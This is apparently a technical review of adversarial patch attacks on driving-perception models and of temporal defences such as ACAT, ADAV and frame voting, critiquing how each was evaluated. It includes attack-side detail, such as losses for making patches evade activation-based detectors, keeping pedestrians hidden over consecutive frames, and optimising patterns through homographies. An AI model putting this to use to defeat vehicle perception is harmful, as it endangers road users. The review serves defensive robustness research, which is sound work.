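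The attacker first needs a patch for that particular site. The tool records 100 images there without a patch, along with the exact positions of the camera and billboard. Software uses these positions to project a trial pattern onto the billboard in each image and compute gradients, which the Unreal engine does not supply. The researchers optimise a separate pattern for each network. For the test, CARLA renders the finished pattern on the billboard, which measures 3.7 by 7.4 metres, in 50 new images instead of using the simpler digital projection.

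Each test set has a matching set with a random pattern on the billboard and another with no pattern. All three use the same random seed, so the street, traffic and viewpoint are identical. But the published ACAT results omit the random pattern, so some of the loss under attack may come from visual clutter rather than the attack itself. On the Cityscapes stills, the largest random patch lowered BiSeNet's mIoU from 0.687 to 0.653.

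Because the views are random, the images do not form a video, so Rossolini and colleagues switched off the updates to the trace and threshold. ACAT learned its channel weights from a starting image and applied them unchanged to further images of the same billboard until a reset. The researchers shuffled the 50 images five times and averaged the results. This tests whether a patch's channel signature persists when the viewpoint and traffic change, and whether masking in an early layer then helps the network. The test is harder than video in one respect, because neighbouring video frames look much alike.

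The table below gives the change in BiSeNet's mIoU, in percentage points, relative to the same scene without an adversarial pattern. In "ACAT, true start", the simulator supplied a perfect mask whenever one was needed. In "ACAT, ZMask start", ZMask supplied the mask instead. The means are simple averages of the published scene results, and the last row gives the means for the second network, DDRNet.

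| Scene | No defence | LGS | ZMask | ACAT, ZMask start | ACAT, true start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10.20 | −8.63 | −5.32 | −2.90 | −2.90 |
| 2 | −4.32 | −5.09 | −2.35 | −3.40 | +0.59 |
| 3 | −2.81 | −4.09 | −2.81 | −3.15 | −2.67 |
| 4 | −6.40 | −6.43 | −3.01 | −2.82 | −2.11 |
| 5 | −5.06 | −4.04 | −1.70 | −1.10 | −0.90 |
| 6 | −9.50 | −6.65 | −5.87 | −5.33 | −5.40 |
| 7 | −7.00 | −6.01 | −4.84 | −2.89 | −2.87 |
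| 8 | −2.93 | −1.60 | −3.00 | −5.92 | −0.63 |
| 9 | −6.75 | −5.83 | −5.89 | −5.12 | −0.78 |
| BiSeNet mean | −6.11 | −5.37 | −3.87 | −3.63 | −1.96 |
| DDRNet mean | −3.15 | −3.30 | −2.68 | −1.70 | −0.73 |

The clearest success was in Scene 1, where BiSeNet scored 28.35 without an attack and 18.15 under attack. ACAT raised the score under attack to 25.45, ZMask to 23.03 and LGS to 19.72. Rossolini and colleagues conclude from the full set of results that ACAT consistently outperforms the other methods. The results support this fairly well for the version with a true starting mask. The version that could run in a car, which uses ZMask as its starting method, beat ZMask alone in six of the nine BiSeNet scenes, and its average advantage was only a quarter of a percentage point.

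Scene 8 accounts for much of that small margin. ACAT lost 5.92 points there when it started from ZMask, about twice the loss with no defence. It lost only 0.63 with a true starting mask, so the channel weighting could work on this billboard and the starting mask was at fault. ACAT started only once in this scene, evidently because it had locked on to the wrong region and never met the condition for a reset. In scene 7, it needed 21 new starting masks in 50 images and still recovered more than half of the loss. Frequent resets took time but gave ACAT a chance to discard a bad mask.

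In scene 8, ZMask detected that a patch was present but still gave ACAT a harmful outline. In the thesis, its score there for separating attacked from clean images is 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

The DDRNet results are weaker evidence about defence, because many of the attacks barely worked. In scene 1, the adversarial billboard raised the mIoU from 33.04 to 33.69. Four other billboards lowered the score by less than two points, and only three lowered it by more than three. Although scene 1 had no damage to repair, ZMask reduced the score by 2.27 points, and ACAT with a true start increased it by 1.59, to above the network's score without an attack. A difference of about a point in this table therefore can't be strong evidence for any method.

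DDRNet's scene 7, where the attack caused a loss of 12.69 points, should be more informative, but Rossolini's thesis gives two different results for ZMask there. In the ACAT comparison, ZMask loses 3.58 points, slightly better than the 4.25 for ACAT started from ZMask. In the general comparison of defences on CARLA-GeAR, ZMask loses 12.69, the same as no defence. If the higher loss is right, ACAT recovered most of what ZMask failed to protect, but if the lower one is right, it made ZMask slightly worse. The two sets of ZMask results agree for every BiSeNet scene but for only one DDRNet scene. ZMask's DDRNet ranking is therefore uncertain, and averaging the less favourable set puts it at −3.53, below no defence.

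The way ZMask was tuned for these scenes also inflates its scores. According to the thesis, Rossolini fitted its thresholds for CARLA-GeAR on 100 clean and 100 attacked images, and drew the attacked ones from the same nine billboard sites with different random seeds. The identical BiSeNet scores suggest that the ACAT comparison used this version. The thresholds were thus fitted to images of every test site, though not the exact views, whereas a car on the road would meet a malicious billboard at a new site.

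LGS helped little in either network and often made results worse. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) also found its smoothing relatively weak against patches in CARLA. But LGS is sometimes a stronger baseline. It came second in *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024), which tested a different video defence.

These scores all start low. BiSeNet's mIoU was between 20.6 and 29.7 in the unattacked scenes, compared with 68.7 on Cityscapes, even after the researchers had adjusted the network's normalisation to simulator images. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge the visual gap between CARLA and real street datasets, and warn that CARLA's labels are often too fine for the usual scores to reflect an attack fully. The attacks were also much weaker than on the stills. The worst billboard lowered BiSeNet's score by ten points, while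 the large pasted patch on the stills lowered it by 47. Patch size, rendering and the lower starting score could all contribute, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

### A patch that swings across Cityscapes

For the second test, Rossolini and colleagues took three long sequences from the Cityscapes demonstration video, with frames of 2048 by 1024 pixels, and pasted a moving patch over them. Its position and scale in frame $k$ follow sine functions:

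$$x_k=c_x+500\sin(0.05k+\omega_x)$$
$$y_k=c_y+300\sin(0.05k+\omega_y)$$
$$s_k=1+0.3\sin(0.05k+\omega_s)$$

Here $(c_x,c_y)$ is the centre of the frame, and the phases $\omega$ determine where each cycle begins. The researchers ran the update test described below with five sets of phases.

With these constants, a cycle lasts $2\pi/0.05$, or about 126 frames. The patch's maximum speed in each direction is the amplitude times 0.05, which gives 25 pixels per frame horizontally and 15 vertically. Its scale varies between 0.7 and 1.3. Since all three functions have the same period, the patch follows an ellipse, or a straight line for some phases, and retraces it every cycle.

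The formulas don't depend on the street scene, so the patch slides over cars, road and buildings. A real billboard of width $W$ at distance $Z$ takes up about $fW/Z$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length in pixels, so it grows eightfold as a car approaches from 80 metres to 10. The pasted patch grows by a factor of at most 1.3/0.7, or 1.86, which corresponds to an approach from 37 metres to 20. It then shrinks again, as a real billboard would if the car reversed.

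The researchers chose these settings so that the patch would move smoothly and stay large enough to affect the network. The settings also leave out the two moments of an approach that are hardest for ACAT: when the patch starts as a few pixels and ZMask has to find it, and when the patch hovers around the size that triggers a reset. The sideways motion hardly challenges ACAT, because the defence stores channels instead of positions. The test does vary the background behind the patch and, within narrow limits, the patch's size.

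The patches themselves came in two strengths. An attacker who knows that defences look for over-activation can try to keep it low, and Rossolini and colleagues simulated this with a parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1. In the notation used earlier for EOT, the patch is

$$\delta_\beta=\arg\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;\gamma\sim\Gamma}\big[(1-\beta)\,L_{act}+\beta\,L_{adv}\big]$$

where $L_{act}$ measures how far activations in the patch area depart from normal, averaged over several layers, and $L_{adv}$ is the usual attack loss. At $\beta=1$ the attacker ignores over-activation. Lower values produce a quieter patch that also does less damage. Rossolini gives a second reason for using such patches: printing and filming a pattern weakens the activations that it causes, so a quieter digital patch is closer to a real one.

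The video test used $\beta=0.6$ and $\beta=0.8$. Both lie within the range from 0.5 to 1 that Rossolini used to fit ZMask on Cityscapes, so neither tests the starting method on unfamiliar settings. The attack is also weaker than an adaptive one, because its loss includes neither ACAT's channel weights nor ACAT's reset rule.

Without labels, the researchers scored the defences' masks by Mask-IoU and did not score the segmentation.

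| Method | BiSeNet, β = 0.6 | BiSeNet, β = 0.8 | DDRNet, β = 0.6 | DDRNet, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZMask | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ACAT, true start | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Early layer alone, no weighting, updates or smoothing | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LGS is missing because it smooths the image and produces no mask to compare.

The bottom row is the strongest evidence for channel weights. A plain threshold on the early layer of DDRNet finds practically nothing, while the full method finds most of the patch in the same layer. ACAT performed worse in deeper layers of DDRNet. At $\beta=0.6$, Mask-IoU fell from 0.86 in the second layer to 0.72 in the third and 0.52 in the fifth. One cell of the feature map covers 8 by 8 image pixels in the second layer and 32 by 32 in the fifth, so a mask from a deep layer can only be a coarse outline.

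ACAT leads ZMask in the table, but the comparison is uneven because ACAT began with a perfect mask and ZMask received no help. Rossolini and colleagues also ran ACAT from ZMask's own masks to test how often the trace needs refreshing, varying the number of frames between updates of the weights and threshold. ACAT's average Mask-IoU was higher than ZMask's at every interval they tried, even when updates were rare.

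They were surprised by how little the updates mattered and attributed this partly to the Cityscapes videos being "rather static". The background changes slowly, so the patch keeps activating much the same channels, and they expect more dynamic scenes to need regular updates. The pasting probably contributes too, because apart from resizing, the pattern has the same pixels in every frame, with no shadow or glare to alter its signature. The experiment therefore shows that ACAT can do without updates when the background and patch change little, but not whether the updates would keep pace with a real billboard on a bend.

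Mask-IoU also doesn't distinguish between masking too much and masking too little. ZMask could score 0.66 by covering the whole patch plus an area of street about half the patch's size, which could hide a pedestrian. It could also score 0.66 by marking only patch pixels but missing a third of them, which could leave the attack working.

### The saving in computing time

Rossolini and colleagues also timed the defences on the altered videos. ZMask took about as long as the undefended network when it detected no attack and roughly twice as long when it did. ACAT needs only one pass per frame once it has a trace, which brought its average time close to that of LGS. MaskNet, a defence that runs a second network on every image, was slower with or without an attack.

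The number of passes ACAT saves depends on how often it restarts. If each start takes two passes and each remaining frame takes one, a single start in 50 frames gives an average of 1.02 passes per frame. In scene 7 with DDRNet, ACAT needed 33 starting masks for 50 images, which would raise the average to 1.66. ZMask alone needs two passes on every frame in which it detects the patch.

A car's designer needs to know more than the average. Suppose that one pass takes 50 milliseconds and the camera delivers a frame every 83. The output is on time if a frame needs only one pass, but two passes take 100 milliseconds, so it is late whenever ACAT starts or restarts, including when the attack is first detected. The researchers measured their times on a server with NVIDIA A100 data-centre graphics processors, and the margins could be quite different on a vehicle's computer.

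### Repaired output on a real sequence

The billboard test measures the network's output, but on separate views with the updates switched off. In the Cityscapes test, all of ACAT runs on consecutive frames, but only the placement of the mask is measured. Neither test measures how well the defence repairs the segmentation of a real street over time. Rossolini and colleagues illustrate the repair with one frame from the Cityscapes sequence.

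A mask with 90% overlap may not fully restore the output. In simulated scene 6, BiSeNet still lost 5.4 of the original 9.5 points even when ACAT started with a true mask. The published results do not include the mask overlap for that scene, so the remaining loss could come from a poor later mask or from damage that a good mask did not undo.

The researchers could have filled this gap without hand-drawn labels by using the network's output on each unpatched frame as the reference. Comparing that with the defended output, outside the patch, would show how much of the street the attack still changed and for how many frames in a row. Rossolini does something similar elsewhere in the thesis to judge a printed patch filmed outdoors. He covers the patch with a white area and treats the network's output on the covered image as correct.

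The published tests also give no scores for ACAT on unattacked video, so its false alarms are unknown. They could matter, because in scene 9 of the CARLA-GeAR comparison, ZMask lowered BiSeNet's score by 4.76 points when the billboard had no adversarial pattern. When ZMask is applied to single frames, it starts again with each frame. ACAT might turn the same mistake into a lasting blind area, because it would learn the channels of a harmless object and follow them until the mask became small enough for a reset.

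Rossolini and colleagues presented ACAT at a conference on cyber-physical systems in 2024, and the 2025 thesis includes both tests with the same scores. The thesis proposes further work on transformer networks, on perturbations that fool a model across many images, and on architectures or training that limit over-activation. Its proposals do not include a labelled, attacked video sequence. Nesti and colleagues call for scores that measure the effect of an attack better than mIoU does.

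## Patches pasted onto recorded driving video

Rossolini and colleagues pasted a patch into Cityscapes video, moved it along a fixed ellipse, and scored only how well the defence located it. Other researchers have pasted patches into recorded traffic and then measured what the detector still detected. Pasting takes little enough effort that researchers can attack hours of video, but they must decide how the patch enters, moves and grows, and those choices can strongly affect a defence's score.

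### From a clean recording to an attacked one

The researcher starts with a clean recording and a patch, usually one optimised on still images. The next step is to choose the frame in which the patch appears, its path across the picture and its size along the way. Software then overwrites the pixels underneath. If $x_t$ is clean frame $t$ and $\delta$ is the patch, the attacked frame is

$$x'_t=(1-m_t)\odot x_t+m_t\odot T_t(\delta)$$

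where $T_t$ moves and resizes the patch, $m_t$ is 1 on the pixels it covers and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) notes that most evaluations keep the patch in a fixed position, such as the centre or a corner of the image. The choice of position may not matter much for some detectors. Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues tried 33 positions against one detector in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection* (2022), and its average precision varied by only a few percentage points.

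Everything outside the pasted patch stays real, including the sensor noise, the rain on the windscreen and the behaviour of other drivers. But a patch that is simply pasted in lacks the perspective, shadows and occlusion that a printed object would have. It looks too bright in night video, and it stays sharp when the car's movement blurs everything around it.

It also has no fixed place in the world. Suppose a poster of width $W$ stands at a distance $X$ to the side of a car's straight path and $Z$ ahead of the camera, whose focal length is $f$ pixels. Its width in the picture is $s=fW/Z$, and its horizontal distance from the point towards which the car is driving is $u=fX/Z$. Therefore

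$$\frac{u}{s}=\frac{X}{W}$$

and the ratio stays constant during the approach. A poster two metres wide and six metres to the side always appears three of its own widths from that point, moving outwards exactly as fast as it grows. If software chooses the path and the size separately, the patch will not move like a roadside object.

These errors can favour either the attack or the defence. A sharp, bright, square-on patch is probably a stronger attack than its printed version, but its texture is also easier to detect. Any defence that looks for sudden change can easily catch a patch that appears suddenly in the middle of the picture.

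### ADAV on dashcam video

Jaden Mu's *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* presents ADAV (Adversarial Defense for Autonomous Vehicles), a defence designed to counter patches that make a detector miss most or all objects in view. For the detector, Mu trained YOLOv5s, a small, fast network, from scratch on the 70,000 training images of BDD100K.

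For every frame, YOLOv5s produces 25,200 candidate boxes before discarding the weak ones. ADAV compares this raw output with the output from half a second earlier and computes the mean squared difference. Between two clean frames, the difference averaged 25.5 (standard deviation 6.2). When one of them contained a patch, it averaged 46.9 (standard deviation 4.7). If the difference exceeds a threshold $k$, ADAV treats the change as a patch coming into view.

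ADAV then has to find the patch. It computes how strongly each pixel contributes to the difference between the two outputs, and adds up these contributions in overlapping squares of 20 by 20 pixels. It masks every square whose total exceeds

$$n=\tilde x+\lambda Q$$

where $\tilde x$ is the median total in that image, $Q$ the interquartile range and $\lambda$ a constant. The detector runs again on the masked image, and the new output joins a queue of outputs that ADAV treats as clean and uses as references half a second later. Mu chose $k$ and $\lambda$ by a grid search that gave equal weight to performance with and without an attack, but does not say whether the videos used for tuning were separate from the test videos.

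Mu selected 100 videos at random from BDD100K and made an attacked copy of each, giving 240,000 frames in all. In each copy, the patch appears at a random position between one and ten seconds into the video. It then moves between random points at random speeds while its scale follows a sine curve between 0.2 and 2. Mu optimised the patch over random positions and scales to lower the detector's confidence, but did not include ADAV in the optimisation.

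| Defence | mAP@50, attacked | mAP@50, clean | Frames per second, attacked | Frames per second, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 | 0.46 | 63 | 63 |
| Local gradients smoothing | 0.30 | 0.38 | 35 | 35 |
| JPEG compression | 0.23 | 0.41 | 8 | 8 |
| Universal Defense Frame | 0.20 | 0.43 | 62 | 63 |
| ADAV | 0.36 | 0.44 | 20 | 56 |

ADAV recovered 0.14 of the 0.24 lost to the attack and reduced performance on clean video by only 0.02. The Universal Defense Frame, a precomputed border meant to cancel the patch's effect, performed worse than no defence.

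The patch may do some of its damage simply by covering objects. At scale 1 it covers 9.8% of the detector's input, so at scale 2 it would cover about 39% and hide many objects completely. Mu shows one still image in which a white patch of the same size leaves the detections intact, but reports no score for the videos with a white or random patch.

### False alarms and late frames

Mu reports how well ADAV's first stage recognises attacked frames, separately for large and small patches. For patch scales above 0.8, recall was 0.95, precision 0.83 and accuracy 0.88. For scales below 0.8, recall was 0.52, precision 0.71 and accuracy 0.67.

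These figures imply a false-alarm rate that the study does not give. Suppose that the large-patch test had equal numbers of attacked and clean frames. With recall $R$ and precision $P$, the share of clean frames that ADAV flagged is

$$a=R\cdot\frac{1-P}{P}=0.95\times\frac{0.17}{0.83}\approx 0.19$$

The accuracy would then be $(0.95+0.81)/2=0.88$, which matches the published value and supports the assumption of equal numbers. The small-patch figures give a similar rate, around 20%.

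At 30 frames per second, a rate of 19% means almost six false alarms in every second of ordinary driving. Because real attacks are rare, almost every alarm in traffic would be false, which makes the alarms useless as a warning to the rest of the vehicle. Mu accepts the false alarms because the second stage may find no suspicious square on a clean image and leave it unchanged. The small loss in clean mAP suggests that this often happens, or that the masks usually miss the objects that count towards mAP.

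The rate is also higher than expected from the published differences between frames. If both sets of differences followed bell curves, a threshold of about 39 would catch 95% of the patched pairs and flag only one or two clean pairs in a hundred. Clean driving may sometimes change the detector's output far more than the standard deviation implies, such as when the car turns a corner. The references in the queue may also be worse in operation than in those pairs, since many come from masked images.

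On the T4 graphics processor that Mu used, ADAV took 50 milliseconds to process an attacked frame, but a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. ADAV would therefore fall behind the video during an attack and have to skip frames or deliver late results. The 56 frames per second for clean video may describe only frames that pass the first stage. If false alarms also sent 19% of clean frames through a 50-millisecond second stage, the average would be closer to 40 frames per second.

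### The clean first half second

ADAV needs half a second of clean output before it can begin. Mu assumes that this output is already clean or that another defence, such as local gradients smoothing, has cleaned it. The assumption always held in the test because no patch appeared during the first second. It could fail on a road if the car starts up, or its software restarts, while a patch is in view.

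An error after the start could matter more, because when the first stage misses a patch, the corrupted output enters the queue as a clean reference. Half a second later ADAV compares one corrupted output with another. The two differ little, so it may miss the patch again. Mu's patches often first appear at a size that changes the output abruptly, while a real poster starts as a few pixels. At 50 km/h a car covers about seven metres in half a second, so a poster 80 metres away grows by about 9% and one 20 metres away by about 53%. ADAV may therefore store many slightly corrupted outputs before the patch is large enough to trigger an alarm.

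The test includes some gradual growth, because each patch shrinks and grows again, and ADAV still flagged 95% of the frames with large patches. But a roadside patch would look that large for only a small part of a normal approach. If scale 1 means the size at which Mu trained the patch, a patch at scale 0.8 spans a quarter of the picture's width. For a camera with a 60-degree horizontal field of view, a poster two metres wide reaches that size only seven metres away, and if it stands six metres to the side, it will already have left the picture. This poster would then appear only at sizes where ADAV recognised about half of the attacked frames. Mu considers small patches less important because they do less damage, but does not publish mAP by patch size, so it is unknown how much damage the missed patches do.

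Mu also does not say where the correct boxes for 240,000 frames came from. BDD100K has labels for only a small share of its frames. If the boxes had come from running the same YOLOv5s on clean frames, the undefended detector would have had a perfect clean score, but it scored 0.46, close to the 0.47 it reached after training. Mu may have scored only the labelled frames, which could be as few as one per video, or taken labels from another model. A score based on 100 labelled frames would be much less certain than one based on all 240,000, and it could not show how long the detector kept missing objects.

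### When the detector itself remembers

ADAV adds a memory to a detector that processes each frame alone, whereas 3D detectors such as BEVFormer already combine features from several frames. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2023) used a small subset of nuScenes to compare such detectors with versions that use images from a single moment. They placed a patch at the centre of every target object, scaled to the object's size, and also ran attacks that slightly altered every pixel.

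They attacked only the current frame for BEVDepth4D and BEVDet4D, which combine it with one recent frame. They attacked every frame for BEVFormer, which updates its memory continuously. The table gives the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. The attacked scores are averages over patch and pixel attacks. Each pair lists the score for the version without memory first, then the score for the version with it.

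| Detector | Frames attacked | Clean NDS | Attacked NDS | Share of clean score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDepth | current only | 0.406 → 0.484 | 0.149 → 0.214 | 37% → 44% |
| BEVDet | current only | 0.377 → 0.457 | 0.107 → 0.159 | 28% → 35% |
| BEVFormer-Base | all | 0.413 → 0.518 | 0.159 → 0.145 | 38% → 28% |
| BEVFormer-Small | all | 0.262 → 0.479 | 0.132 → 0.159 | 50% → 33% |

The shares are rough because the clean scores come from the full validation set and the attacked scores from the subset, but the pattern is clear. Memory helped when the earlier frame was clean, but it left the detector with a smaller share of its normal performance when every frame was attacked. Xie and colleagues conclude that clean earlier frames can mitigate an attack but that errors can accumulate when the attack continues.

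The evidence for accumulation is weaker for patches than for pixel attacks. With patches aimed at the object's class, BEVFormer-Base scored 0.178 without memory and 0.169 with it. With patches aimed at the object's position, it scored 0.191 in both cases. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the attack condition from that of the detector's design, because neither BEVDepth4D nor BEVDet4D faced a continuous attack.

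Xie and colleagues compared continuous attack with a single attacked frame on one model, measuring how far each moved the model's internal features from their clean values. Under continuous attack, the error rose quickly from 0.11 at the first frame to 0.27 at the third, then stayed between 0.22 and 0.28 up to the eleventh. Attacking only the eleventh frame, after ten clean ones, produced an error of 0.16, compared with 0.22 at that frame under continuous attack.

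Attacking only the current frame simulates a poster at the instant it comes into view, which is easier for a detector to withstand than a poster that stays in view. Suppose a detector averages its confidence over four frames, with a confidence of 1 in each clean frame, and reports an object when the average is at least 0.5. A patch that lowers the confidence by $d$ in the last frame only needs $d>2$ to hide the object, while a patch that does so in all four frames needs $d>0.5$. Once a poster has been in view for longer than the detector's memory, the detector no longer has the clean frames that helped BEVDepth4D.

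Pavlitskaya and colleagues attacked a detector that fuses four frames taken half a second apart. They optimised one patch for all images and pasted it into every frame. The patch covered about 1% of the picture but cut average precision for cars on two driving datasets, from 73.2 to 6.2 on nuScenes and from 74.8 to 13.6 on KITTI. Because the patch stays at a fixed position in the image, it resembles a sticker on the windscreen more than a poster by the road. Even so, the result shows that fusing frames does not by itself protect a detector.

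They also attacked parts of the sequence on KITTI, using faint noise over the whole image instead of a patch. Noise in all four frames reduced average precision from 74.8 to 2.1. Attacking only the current frame was much less effective, and the attack grew stronger with each earlier frame they added. Even noise in the oldest frame alone, one and a half seconds before the prediction, lowered average precision to 58.5.

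Training on attacked sequences worked better than relying on memory. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained the detector with patches, then optimised a new patch against it. Its score for cars on nuScenes was still 61.9 under this attack, compared with 74.0 on clean images. Training with faint noise gave no protection against patches, and the score fell to 3.5. They warn that the hardened detectors remain vulnerable to attacks optimised for a single sequence, although in the example they illustrate, the detector still found several cars despite such a patch.

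### A fixed print with a flickering effect

A white-box attacker who works on one image at a time produces a new pattern for every frame, which no printed object can do. This makes the attack look stronger in a test, because each pattern fits its own frame better than a single print could. But a defence that checks temporal consistency can use the changes between frames to help detect the attack.

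Even one fixed pattern can have an unsteady effect, because it may fool the detector from one angle and not from the next. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, tried to remove this flicker from a pattern printed on clothing, which should hide the wearer from pedestrian detectors. For each frame $t$ in a sequence of $T$ frames, they define a score, here called $q_t$, between 0 and 1 that is close to 1 when the detector misses the person. The attacker minimises a weighted average of the shortfalls $1-q_t$, which can be written as

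$$L=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1-q_t)}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=\alpha^{T-t}(1+\lambda r_t),\qquad r_1=0,\quad r_{t+1}=q_t\,(1+r_t)$$

The term $r_t$ counts how many frames in a row the person has been hidden just before frame $t$, and it drops back to about zero after a detection. With $\lambda=1$, and ignoring the decay factor $\alpha$, a frame that follows five hidden frames has a weight of 6, compared with 1 for a frame that follows a detection, so the optimisation concentrates on keeping long runs unbroken. Huang and colleagues used sequences of eight frames. Adding this term to a basic version of the attack raised its success rate against YOLOv5n only from 82.8% to 85.4%, but that rate is an average over frames, which is the wrong measure for a term about runs. In a simulated street crossing, the complete attack typically hid a person from YOLOv2 for about 11 consecutive frames, and at most for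 about 29.

Huang and colleagues then tested several clothing patterns on nuScenes against Sparse4D-v3, a 3D detector that carries information from frame to frame. Two earlier patterns, T-SEA and AdvReal, reached a "success rate" of 36.2%, practically the same as the 36.0% with no pattern. AdvSerial reached 65.8% and lowered average precision from 60.0 to 51.9. They conclude that the detector's temporal fusion filters out perturbations that vary between frames, and that AdvSerial succeeds because its effect is steady.

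Their other results do not fit this explanation well. AdvTshirt, an older pattern made without the term for consecutive frames, reached 64.6%, almost as much as AdvSerial, and NatPatch, also older, reached 57.8%. T-SEA and AdvReal may have failed because their patterns do not transfer to this detector. Testing the same patterns with the detector's memory switched off would distinguish between the two explanations, but Huang and colleagues report no such test. They also do not describe how they put the clothing onto pedestrians in recorded nuScenes images, and that process could have made some patterns unsteady.

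### Voting on traffic signs

Flicker matters just as much to a defence that takes a vote over recent frames. Suppose a patch makes a sign reader fail in 30% of frames, and the car accepts the majority reading of five. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least three in five is

$$\binom53 0.3^3\,0.7^2+\binom54 0.3^4\,0.7+0.3^5\approx 0.16$$

and voting cuts the attack's success almost in half. If the patch fools either all five frames or none, success stays at 30%. A researcher who attacks each frame independently will credit the vote with an improvement that a printed patch might not allow.

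*Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles* (Joshi, Koda and Phadke, 2025) combines a vote with a second camera. The system first applies filters that coarsen the colours and smooth the image, then uses either the medium-range or the long-range camera, depending on which gives the more confident prediction for a frame. The journal version (Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes a vote over five to seven frames and a set of 500 clips from three public datasets and the team's own recordings in Texas. On 100 test clips, the complete defence reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%. Voting contributed about 3 points of the total mAP gain of almost 10.

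The study contains little evidence about patches. Most of its disturbances imitate rain, glare, dirt and similar natural effects, and its success rate counts every missed or misread object, including those the detector would have missed anyway. The researchers also photographed printed signs under 15 kinds of disturbance and measured a failure rate of 28.7%, compared with 31.2% for the digital versions. None of the 15 was an optimised patch, and the researchers call the sample too small for firm conclusions.

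The one-second clips are also too short to show a whole disturbance, which Joshi and colleagues describe as lasting two to five seconds, or the recovery afterwards. The 2025 version describes sequences of at least 15 seconds and a defence that includes defensive distillation, a training method. The 2026 version has one-second clips and no such training, yet both versions report the same mAP of 79.8% and the same fall in attack success. Until somebody repeats the test, its results are weak evidence for voting as a defence.

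In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) cast a digital shadow over signs in GTSRB, a German dataset that follows signs as a car approaches. The shadow keeps the same shape and opacity throughout a sequence while its scale changes. Because their shadow generator has no usable gradients, the researchers searched with a genetic algorithm, which varies many candidate shadows and keeps the most successful. They count an attack on a sequence as successful if the classifier misreads at least $\tau$ of its $T$ frames. Success ranged from 52.3% to 87.5%, depending on $\tau$ and the type of shadow. This measure is closer than an average over all frames to how an attack would affect a system that votes across frames, but it does not distinguish scattered failures from consecutive ones.

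### Giving the patch a place and a light

More realistic pasting can restore some of what simple pasting loses. In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) argue that digital tests may be misleading if they ignore a patch's pose, location and lighting. Their benchmark contains over 14,000 traffic signs in real street photographs from the Mapillary Vistas dataset, each with its own geometric and lighting transformation. Software first adjusts the patch's brightness and contrast to match the light on the sign. It then matches points on a flat, front-facing template to the same points on the photographed sign, warps the patch to fit and applies it through a mask. A patch on a shaded, angled sign therefore looks dark and slanted, and its pattern covers fewer pixels.

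Hingun and colleagues worked with single images. In a video, the transformations would also have to be consistent from frame to frame, or the patch would flicker.

Fixing the object in three dimensions avoids part of this problem. *SABER* (2025) does so on nuScenes, where the position of each camera and labelled vehicle is known. In the standard test, the attack places a virtual 3D object 0.1 metres from the right rear corner of the target vehicle. The success rate is $1-N_{\text{adv}}/N_{\text{init}}$, where $N_{\text{adv}}$ is the number of vehicles the detector finds with the optimised object in place and $N_{\text{init}}$ is the number it finds with the object before optimisation. Vehicles that the detector misses merely because an object blocks them therefore don't count as successes.

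The *SABER* test uses 6,019 labelled moments, half a second apart. Vehicle positions are not labelled in the frames in between, so a researcher attacking the complete video would have to estimate those positions.

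## Tracking benchmarks made from simulated video

A simulator records every object's position in every frame, so researchers never have to estimate where a vehicle was between two labelled moments. DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored shared tests on such video under its Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme. According to DARPA's *GARD*, defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and evaluations often relied on simplistic measures that might have little to do with security. The agency wanted defences against broad categories of attack and a testbed of defined scenarios for measuring them.

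Two Six Technologies developed that testbed, Armory. Each scenario specifies a dataset, a vision model, the attacker's aims and abilities, and the scores. A configuration file selects the attack and the defence. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, both follow the interfaces of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, so a researcher can swap the defence without changing the rest of the test.

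Armory's *Scenarios* describes two open-loop tests on CARLA video. In one, the GoTurn tracker follows a single walking pedestrian. In the other, the ByteTrack tracker links the pedestrians that a Faster R-CNN detector finds in each frame. The attacker has to fit a patch to a placeholder in the scene and keep its texture constant throughout the video, as on a printed poster.

### From a green rectangle to a patch

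CARLA renders the whole video with a green placeholder, and Armory adds the patch afterwards. The dataset stores the positions of the placeholder's four corners in each frame, along with information about the lighting. Software uses this data to stretch the attacker's pattern to fit the placeholder and to adjust its colours to the light.

The stretching step is a homography, the transformation that relates a flat surface to its image in a camera. A point $(a,b)$ on the pattern lands at image position

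$$(u,v)=\left(\frac{h_1a+h_2b+h_3}{h_7a+h_8b+1},\;\frac{h_4a+h_5b+h_6}{h_7a+h_8b+1}\right)$$

Each corner gives two equations, one for $u$ and one for $v$, so four corners are just enough to determine the eight unknowns $h_1,\dots,h_8$.

This calculation takes place outside the game engine, and software can differentiate it. If $x'_t$ is frame $t$ with the pattern $\delta$ inserted, the gradient for the whole video is

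$$\nabla_\delta L=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\frac{\partial x'_t}{\partial \delta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x'_t}L$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to each frame's pixels, propagates it back through the homography and sums the results over all $T$ frames. The method depends on accurate corner coordinates. Ecosyste.ms' *Homography-based Method to Compute Green Screen Coordinates* (2023) describes a program that corrects them because the patch appeared to move in some of Armory's multi-object videos.

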